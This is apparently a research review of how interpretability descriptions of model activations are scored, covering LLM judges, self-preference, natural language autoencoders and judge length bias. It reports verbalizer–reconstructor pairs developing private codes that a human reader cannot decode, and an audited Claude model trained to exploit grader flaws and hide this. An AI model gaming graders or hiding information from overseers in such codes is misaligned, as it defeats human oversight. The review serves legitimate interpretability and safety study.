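| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
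| Claude | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A person | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B | Claude | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Llama 70B did not visibly favor its own labels. It scored Claude's about the same, and in simulation it did better with labels written by a person, although the person labelled only 100 features. The smaller Llama's labels scored lowest despite coming from the same family. A large family advantage seems unlikely in this set-up, but a small one could be hidden if Claude's labels are slightly better, because the two effects would cancel out.

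*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* makes a similar comparison with a different pair of models. Gemini Flash gave its own labels an average simulation score of 0.74 on Pythia and 0.67 on Apertus, and gave GPT-4o-mini's labels 0.75 and 0.71. Detection and fuzzing scores differed by 0.006 or less. Again the scorer didn't favor its own labels on average, though GPT-4o-mini's labels were longer, which may have raised their scores.

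Average scores can be similar even when scores for individual features differ. When the explainer changed, the ICC for simulation was only 0.57 on Pythia and 0.44 on Apertus, much lower than under paraphrase. Both explainers received the same texts, so their descriptions probably emphasized different things. Detection scores were more consistent, but the two explainers' lists of the ten best-described Pythia features overlapped only about 2.6 times as much as random lists would. Someone who picks the best-described features for further study may therefore get different ones depending on the explainer.

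Two other papers kept the labels and changed only the judge. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, rescored its features with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE method. Both judges are OpenAI models, so this comparison tests whether using a smaller model affects the scores, but not whether using a different model family does.

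*From Input to Output* (2026) compared judges from different developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first judged hypotheses about 250 features of Google's Gemma, some about a feature's effect on the output and others about its overall function. GPT-5.6-Sol then judged the same hypotheses from the same evidence, without access to the first verdicts. The judges agreed on whether a hypothesis passed in 87% of cases for effects on the output and 80% for overall function. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many hypotheses passed, since two judges that each passed 90% of hypotheses at random would agree 82% of the time.

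Judges may also agree because they share a prior, such as the association between the name Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan. Neither paper swapped the explainer model, so neither can show whether a judge favors labels written by a model from its own family.

### Choosing the best of several labels

A scorer's preferences matter more when its scores decide which labels people see. Transluce, a research lab, used scores this way to label all 458,752 neurons in one component of Llama 3.1 8B. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe the procedure:

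1. GPT-4o-mini writes many candidate labels for a neuron, with varied prompts so that the candidates differ.
2. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate. Its test set has the neuron's twenty strongest held-out texts and five random ones.
3. The candidate with the highest correlation becomes the neuron's label.
4. GPT-4o-mini trains on the winning labels of 2,000 neurons, with the best of 50 candidates for each, and learns to write labels like them.
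5. The trained explainer writes 25 new candidates per neuron for the public database, and the simulator again picks the best.

The gain from selecting among candidate labels can be large. For one neuron, the candidates included "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Selection clearly removed some poor labels, such as two vague candidates about technical terms that scored 0.04 and 0.01.

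But the simulator rewards whatever raises its score. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true fit $q$ and a preference $b$ that has nothing to do with fit, such as a liking for a certain phrasing. If $q$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, the preference's expected share of the gain from selection is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

With invented standard deviations of 0.15 for fit and 0.05 for preference, choosing the best of 25 candidates raises the score by about 0.31 on average, of which a tenth, 0.03, comes from preference. If the explainer improves until the standard deviation of fit is also 0.05, the gain shrinks to 0.14 and half of it comes from preference. Training the explainer on the winners then makes it use the favored phrasing in later labels, before any selection.

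Choi and colleagues checked for a different problem, that a winning label might suit only the texts used to select it. On new texts, the scores fell by just 0.04 on average. This suggests the labels were not closely tied to the selection texts, but the same simulator scored both sets, so a simulator bias would have raised both scores.

The simulator in this project had unusual opportunities to acquire biases during training. Choi and colleagues trained a small Llama in two stages to predict real activations from GPT-4o-mini's labels, using in the second stage the labels that the first-stage simulator had ranked highest. A simulator trained this way can learn which activations usually go with the explainer's labels. If GPT-4o-mini often wrote "common verbs in informal text" for neurons that fire on "gonna", the simulator could learn to predict activity on "gonna" from that label, though a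 person reading it would have no reason to.

Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator may give higher scores to labels that people find less interpretable. They used a larger Llama model that had no such training to check its scores on 100 neurons.

| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels | Neurons on which the automated label won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
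| Untrained Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated labels scored about a tenth higher than the human ones in both rows, so the advantage was not limited to the trained simulator. But the comparison is not fully independent, because the person could consult the trained simulator while writing and kept the best-scoring of about three drafts per neuron. The simulator's biases may therefore have influenced the human labels too. Each automated label was the best of 25. Both simulators also belong to the Llama 3.1 family, as does the model whose neurons they were scoring.

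The test set also has the usual weakness of top-and-random sampling. Choi and colleagues included the five random texts to penalize broad labels, but so few texts would rarely distinguish "the word stop" from the exact condition. After trying the labels in practice, they concluded that a score based on precision would be useful.

### One model as both explainer and judge

Some current work uses one model to both describe features and score them. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose an SAE that learns, for each token, from the layer that matters most to the model's next prediction. They sampled 100 features per method and gave GPT-4o the texts on which each feature fired. GPT-4o described each feature and scored the consistency of its activations from 1 to 5. ScopeSAE averaged 4.44 at the main setting, compared with 4.25 for the next-best method and 4.15 for a standard one.

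In ScopeSAE's scoring, GPT-4o rates the same texts it has just described. It could notice that they all contain "stop", write "the word stop" and give a 5, without having to predict whether the feature fires on "bus stop". In a detection test, even if one model does both jobs, it scores the label in a separate step and on unseen texts, so a label that leaves out something important should score lower.

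GPT-4o described and rated the features for every method, so if it overrated its own descriptions uniformly, the effect would cancel out when Zeng and colleagues compare SAEs. The comparison would be biased only if GPT-4o overrated some kinds of feature more than others, for example those whose texts share an obvious word. Zeng and colleagues also took the sensible precaution of having people check GPT-4o's ratings. The scores still measure how coherent GPT-4o judged the texts to be more than how well its descriptions would predict new activations.

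Papers don't always make clear whether the same model writes and scores the descriptions. *SAEBench* (2025) names GPT-4o-mini as its judge, then says that "another LLM judge" scores the descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses SAEBench, describes a single judge that drafts the description and then predicts which texts activate the feature. Readers need the exact name of the model in each role to tell whether a shared prior could have affected the scores.

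### A design that would isolate a family effect

To measure a family effect, every explainer's labels have to go to every scorer, with the same features and the same test texts throughout. The score for feature $f$ with explainer $e$ and scorer $s$ can then be written as

$$y_{fes} = \mu + a_f + b_e + c_s + d_{es} + \varepsilon_{fes}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_f$ is how easy the feature is to describe, $b_e$ is how good the explainer is, $c_s$ is how generous or capable the scorer is, and $\varepsilon_{fes}$ is noise. The interaction $d_{es}$ is what remains for a particular pairing. A family effect would make it positive when the explainer and scorer are related. The following averages are invented:

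| | Scorer from family A | Scorer from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer from family A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Explainer from family B | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Explainer A seems better by 0.06 when only the family A scorer is used, while explainer B seems better by 0.02 when only the family B scorer is used. Explainer-scorer pairs from the same family average 0.76 and pairs from different families average 0.72, so the family advantage is 0.04. Explainer A is also better overall by 0.02, and scorer A gives scores that are 0.06 higher on average, but neither difference contributes to the family advantage.

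The experiment need not be very large. If noise moves each score by about 0.25 and is independent across the four cells, the standard error of the family advantage over 250 features is about 0.016. An advantage of 0.04 would then be distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.02 probably would not.

The published comparisons come close to this design. Paulo and colleagues report three of the four cells for Llama 70B and Claude, omitting Claude scoring its own labels. If there were no family effect and medians added up like averages, the other three detection scores would put the missing one at around 0.73. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports the two cells in which Gemini Flash is the scorer. Having GPT-4o-mini score the existing labels on the same texts would supply the other two.

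A positive interaction could have a cause other than family, such as label length. If family A's explainer writes long labels and its scorer gives long labels higher scores, the result looks like a family effect. Repeating the experiment with labels of equal length, or with a model from a third family rewriting all of them in one style, would help separate the two. The design also needs at least two models from each family to distinguish a scorer that gives higher scores only to its own labels from one that does so for its whole family's.

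## Experiments on explainers and scorers trained as a pair

Models from one family share a developer and much of their training data, but an explainer and a scorer are usually trained separately. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains them together. The verbalizer, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which scores it, both start as copies of the model under study. They learn from the same summaries and then train on each other's output. If shared training can raise a score without improving the description, the effect should be easiest to see in an NLA.

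### How the pair trains

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of one token. The reconstructor is a copy of the model under study, cut off at the layer the activation came from. At each step of joint training, the verbalizer writes one or more descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate $R(z)$. Training then updates the reconstructor's weights to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest errors. Joint training therefore optimizes both models to reduce the same squared error, which the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures.

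In detection or simulation, the scorer usually stays fixed while the explainer writes, but in these experiments the scorer learns too. Like the simulator that Transluce trained, it can learn which activations usually go with the explainer's wording, whether or not that wording is true. Unlike in Transluce's setup, the explainer and scorer also adapt to each other at every step.

Exact copies of the original model don't work well at first, because the verbalizer has never had an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be using at the end of each snippet to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations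 from the summaries. Claude never had access to the activations, so at this stage both models were trained on its guesses about what the activations contained.

The warm start typically brought FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start writing helped keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even though FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings through joint training.

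Claude models did the other jobs in the main experiments as well:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Model under study, copied to make the verbalizer and reconstructor | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6 |
| Writing the warm-start summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Splitting descriptions into claims and grading them | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Investigating a misaligned model with the NLA's help | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
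| Grading those investigations | Claude Opus 4.6 |

A shared prior could affect any of these steps. The risk is smaller when Haiku 4.5 grades claims about the text, which it can check, than when it grades claims about what the model was thinking, which no grader can check directly.

### How many of the claims are true

Haiku 4.5 graded claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA by comparing them with the text the model had read. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a theme might be the records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity might be a particular king, and a detail might be a supposed quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named a chronicle that covers the same dynasty but that the passage did not mention.

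During joint training, FVE rose while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. The descriptions did become more informative, as measured by five tests where researchers knew what the activation was likely to contain. All three NLAs improved on these tests with training, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one test. A model that read the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that the activation was necessary.

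Changing what the pair learns at the start tests more directly whether FVE depends on accuracy. Denamganaï summarises an experiment that did this with two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had an ordinary warm start, and the other learned from summaries full of implausible claims. A language model then judged whether the claims in the finished descriptions were plausible, which here means roughly true of the text or of the world, a stricter standard than sounding believable.

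| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Joint training made its descriptions very slightly more accurate and the ordinary NLA's less accurate. The two differed by only 0.02 in FVE, so comparing them by FVE alone would not reveal the tenfold difference in accuracy.

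False descriptions can still carry information. If a verbalizer describes every text about dogs as a text about cats, the reconstructor can learn to produce dog activations from the word "cats". A description may also be wrong about nearly everything except a few useful details, such as the last word of the text.

The experiment used one small model, and Denamganaï notes that the judging model's validity is an open question. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so these percentages probably don't apply to larger models. The comparison between the two NLAs is more informative than either percentage alone, because both were measured with the same judging method.

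### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is part of the objective. A description can be good enough to pick out an activation without correctly saying what that activation does. They imagine a description that says first that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words happen to alter the reconstruction.

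They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That test could have shown the explanation to be wrong, but reconstruction doesn't test a prediction of this kind. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the reference to Texas would score both phrases the same.

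The example is idealised, as Šekrst and Geld say, because a real activation contains more than Texas, and the two phrases would not produce identical reconstructions. Experiments are needed to measure how much a reconstructor favours true descriptions in practice.

These systems identify activations easily. In an independently developed version of the method, which Denamganaï discusses, the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple classifiers trained on the activations gave more accurate information about their contents than the descriptions did.

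Denamganaï measured identification and accuracy on the same descriptions, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test took one activation from each of 40 conversations and scored a candidate description $c$ by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the direction of the real activation:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The other rivals were copies of the correct description in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had changed one claim. A language model confirmed a change in meaning for only 48% of these edits. Against the confirmed rivals, the correct description won 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, averaged over 35 conversations (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%). Changing two or four claims didn't clearly raise the win rate, and the averages for the three conditions were between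 56% and 64%.

When matching descriptions to the 40 activations, the reconstructor chose correctly 94.9% of the time with a rival and 95.0% with the original, so a false claim barely affected whether the description identified its activation.

### One wrong word and four harmless ones

For example, in one conversation, the verbalizer's description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival only changed "trademark" to "copyright", which made one claim false and left the other eight true. A light paraphrase changed four words but kept all nine claims true.

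On average, a one-claim change like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Someone choosing by this score would tend to pick the false description in familiar words over the true one in different words. A description of another conversation increased the angle by 23.86 degrees.

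The small figure has a geometric explanation. The reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, and nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the movement is exactly at right angles, the new error $\theta'$ follows from

$$\cos\theta' = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The reconstruction has moved, but it is hardly any further from the target.

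The paraphrase changed more words than the false claim did, which accounts for at least part of the gap between them. A mechanical swap, which changes one word without deliberately making a claim false, is a better comparison for the false claim. It increased the error by 0.05 degrees, almost the same as the false claim did. The original description still beat the false claims slightly more often than it beat the mechanical swaps, against which it won between 48% and 51% of the time for six ways of choosing the replacement word. This points to a weak preference for truth, although the intervals overlap.

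The 60.2% may be too high because the scorer compared each candidate with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. It may also be too low, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, and a similar NLA for the same model made mostly false claims in the warm-start experiment. If a description says "trademark" when the conversation was about tax, changing the word to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and a good scorer would have no reason to prefer the original. Repeating the test with only original claims that the conversation supports would remove this second doubt.

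All the claims in the test are about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them. The test doesn't cover claims about a model's plans or intentions, and the scorer might do better or worse on those.

### Why true statements can be worthless

Checking only for truth creates the opposite problem, because it accepts empty statements such as "the model is processing text". If a specific statement is true, so is every vaguer statement that follows from it. For example, if it is true that a user is asking about trademark compliance, it is also true that the user is asking about law, and that the user is asking about something.

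Denamganaï corrects for this with a measure called informativeness. If $\mu(c)$ is the share of all activations for which statement $c$ is true, then

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

The logarithm makes the informativeness of independent claims add up. With logarithms to base 2 and some invented shares, the measure looks like this:

| Statement | Share of activations for which it is true | Informativeness |
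|---|---|---|
| The model is processing text | all | 0 |
| The text is about law | 1 in 64 | 6 |
| The user is asking about trademark compliance | 1 in 4,096 | 12 |

A good description is as informative as possible while still being true. Truth is essential because a false claim, such as "the user is asking about copyright compliance", may be just as rare as the claim about trademarks and would score about the same for informativeness.

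Scoring descriptions by reconstruction already discourages vagueness. A description such as "the model is processing text" gives the reconstructor no reason to predict anything other than an average activation, so its FVE would be around zero. But reconstruction is biased towards specific descriptions even when they are false, because a specific falsehood can help narrow down the activation just as a specific truth can. A judge that checks only truth is biased towards vague descriptions instead.

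Informativeness is hard to calculate because it requires estimating how often each claim is true over a large set of activations. For claims about a model's intentions, there is usually no way to tell. Denamganaï's rival descriptions make this calculation unnecessary because each is about as specific as the original.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asked which individual claims a reconstruction depends on. The test changes one claim in a description to a false alternative and measures how much the score drops:

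$$\Delta(c) = \text{score}(z) - \text{score}(z \text{ with claim } c \text{ changed})$$

The score is a rescaled cosine that is 0 for mismatched activations and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold. A grounded claim may still be false, because this test measures only whether the score depends on the claim.

Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims made by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

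These figures are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a check using topics that the activations were known to contain, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. It also changes one claim at a time, so it could miss information that several claims repeat. One language model that Dingeto tried for making the edits often rewrote the words around the claim too, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures come from a different editor, Gemma-4-12B, which changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

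Larger changes to the description show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

The general meaning of a description accounts for most of its score, and most of the specific facts contribute little. This is not entirely due to the scorer, because many of those facts may be missing from the activation. Classifiers that Dingeto trained on single activations recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, but they recovered neither very well.

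A further comparison suggests that familiar style also raises the score. When the reconstructor was given the original text instead of a description, it scored only 0.27, even though that text was the model's entire input. Dingeto attributes part, but not most, of this gap to the reconstructor having specialised in text that resembles the verbalizer's descriptions.

### False words that only the partner understands

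To test the pair with exact answers, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed later by an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity, so it can't contain the last two. In one example, the description got a score of 0.94:

| | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
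|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true claim hardly affects the score, while three false ones do. "Paint" has the largest effect, although the model hasn't yet reached the activity. The word must carry some other information about the activation that the reconstructor can use but a person reading the description could not know.

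Dingeto calls such wording a private code, meaning false words that the pair has learned to rely on for the reconstruction. Nothing in the training requires a code, but codes appeared in all five standard runs, covering two kinds of story. For the parts of the story where they appeared, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims.

Replacing the reconstructor shows whether a code is private. Dingeto trained another reconstructor without any of the verbalizer's descriptions and used it to score them. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, whereas their effect should also have fallen if the new reconstructor had simply been worse. The results were similar when the independent reconstructor was trained on sentences with different phrasing and word order.

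Scores from the original partner were also 0.17 to 0.38 higher than scores from the independent reconstructor. This difference is the most direct measurement available of how much an explainer and scorer can gain by training together, though it comes from very small models with a few dozen possible words.

### Do released NLAs have private codes?

Tests on full-sized NLAs have found much less evidence of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and that the drop did not grow with training. Denamganaï had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not trained with the pair, rewrite descriptions of 60 conversations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to a description of another conversation would have, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far.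 The reconstructor evidently worked almost as well from Qwen's wording as from the explainer's.

A few results were less reassuring. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to another conversation's description, although a judge had found no change in meaning. The outsider's wording also did measurably worse than the verbalizer's own word substitutions when Denamganaï matched the amount of change. Both the outsider and the NLA came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the outsider could share habits with the pair that a person, or a model from another family, would not.

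Paraphrasing also can't detect the kind of code Dingeto found. Rewriting "Mia at the market" as "Mia in the marketplace" changes the words but keeps the false claim, and a reconstructor that treats the two phrases alike could still use it. The small effect of paraphrasing shows that released NLAs don't depend much on exact wording, but their false claims could still carry hidden information.

Swapping reconstructors between pairs is a better test. Denamganaï summarises an experiment that gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the loss in reconstruction accuracy was equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Some of the loss could come from codes, and some would be expected anyway if the two models represent the same text differently. The content that survived the swap isn't necessarily accurate,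 because the descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations. If both pairs had warm starts based on Claude's summaries, they may also have learned some of the same conventions.

The two sets of results are compatible. The story models have small, fixed vocabularies, so giving "paint" a new meaning is easy and has no drawback. A full-sized reconstructor starts with an ordinary understanding of English, and the penalty on the verbalizer discourages it from drifting too far. Dingeto's audit of the released NLA also suggests that simple codes are rare, since a code has to be grounded and only about 2% of the specific claims were grounded. Codes spread over several claims would be harder to detect.

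A test on Pythia-160M, a small but ordinary language model, falls between the two. In its verbalizer's descriptions, 48% of the words were grounded but only 6% were true. The test did not exchange reconstructors, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from a private code and how much from false wording that was close in meaning to the truth.

### Evidence from audits and steering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes rather than trusting each claim, using the descriptions to form hypotheses, and checking those hypotheses by other means. They also found that claims which recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Looking for recurrence helps users spot invented details that change from one token to the next, but not an assumption that the verbalizer makes every time.

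They also tested whether the reconstructor could help find false claims. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to check individual claims with. Šekrst and Geld think this ordering reflects how close a claim is to the text more than whether it is true, and add that the test included no claims about the model's thinking. The flat rate of false claims during training supports their interpretation, because a reconstructor that reliably favoured true claims should have made false ones rarer.

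Steering provides a different kind of evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

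A second experiment ruled out that the edit had simply made a word more likely. The model had been giving even numbers, against the user's request, because its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd numbers more effectively than adding a random vector did.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn some words into activations with a sensible effect on the model. Šekrst and Geld accept this but question whether the second experiment reveals a belief, since the added vector might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. They make a similar point about tests of whether a model knows it is being evaluated. NLA descriptions mentioned evaluation less often when the researchers made prompts more realistic, as expected, but the activation could reflect how artificial the prompt looks even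 if the model has no belief about being tested.

The audits are harder to dismiss. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

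In a larger test, agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade AI answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. The NLA did not help them find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours.

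The verbalizer started as a copy of this misaligned model, so it had the secret knowledge in its weights, and some of what it wrote could have come from there rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who just wants to find the problem, but it makes it harder to judge whether the description fits the activation. Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with describers that answer from their own knowledge. There is some evidence that the activation did matter. NLAs trained on a later layer named specific biases but not the underlying idea about grading models, which earlier work had also failed to find at later layers.

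The researchers judged that an existing rubric for grading the audit gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to accept it. The change may have been fair, but it would tend to help agents with an NLA. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus 4.6's grades matched theirs. They then used the rubric unchanged for every agent.

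### Rewarding accuracy as well as reconstruction

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding true ones during training, using Qwen3-8B with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. When the judge penalised false claims throughout training, there were fewer of them, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. In one example, the source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be false but also less specific.

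The researchers got better results by adding the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps. Opus read the preceding text and four sampled continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9. It was told to give almost no credit for true but empty statements. The reward made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations, but it did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests.

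Opus 4.8 provided both the reward and the accuracy grades, so some of the improvement could come from claims that Opus marks as true but other judges would not. Checking claims against a text reduces this risk, but grades from a different model or from people would make the result more convincing.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one and, in a separate change, added a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. The reconstructor still had to predict only the original layer. Together with the short accuracy phase, these changes improved results on most of their tests. When they instead gave the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, it began to copy the text, reproducing an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE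 of 0.64.

Scores on all the tests improved quickly over the first 100 steps of training on reconstruction. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying how Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction to be kept in a short description.

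When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for grounded claims, the verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences, and the separate audit found no increase in grounded claims. Denamganaï proposes training the explainer and scorer as a pair to prefer true descriptions over close rivals, but has not yet tested this.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During that model's training, small added predictors keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the story experiments, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to about 45%. The improvement applies only to facts chosen in advance, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors.

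## What studies of judges on ordinary text add

The experiments on feature labels leave open whether scorers reward padding or a familiar style, and whether they favour descriptions from their own model family. Researchers have studied both questions much more thoroughly on ordinary text, where a language model judges answers, summaries or program code. Those results are only indirect evidence about activation descriptions, because a judge of answers gives an opinion, while many scorers of descriptions make predictions that researchers can check against real activations.

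### Length

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that padding usually fooled two of the three language-model judges they tested. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

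One remedy is to correct for length afterwards. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers, has a length-controlled version that uses a simple regression, according to *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026). Such a regression estimates how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length, then predicts the preference for two answers of equal length. It corrects for padding and substance alike, so an answer that is longer because it covers more loses some credit it deserved. Feature labels would have the same problem, since the more exact label is often longer.

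*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding and substance separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other padded to nearly three times its length without new facts. In 25 more pairs, a complete answer was paired with the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges nearly always preferred the complete answer to the cut one, but they disagreed about padding. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original. It also gives the same measure for a separate test that compared markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) with plain prose.

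| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of the padding figures could be as high as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity may be due to chance. The preference for padding in Llama and Gemini Pro is too large to be due to chance.

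Padding seems to matter less when a judge rates one answer at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made 50 good answers wordier and had six judges rate them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78, and most of the other judges also rated the wordy versions slightly lower. But the researchers had picked originals that typically scored 9 or 10, so padding had little room to raise the ratings.

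Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, avoided this ceiling with a strict prompt that brought the average rating down to about 5.5. They added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers from nine sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the more susceptible of their seven judges, rated the longer answers higher on all nine sets, but by only 0.16 points on average. Adding a note at the end that the answer had been carefully revised raised Llama's ratings by 0.78 points.

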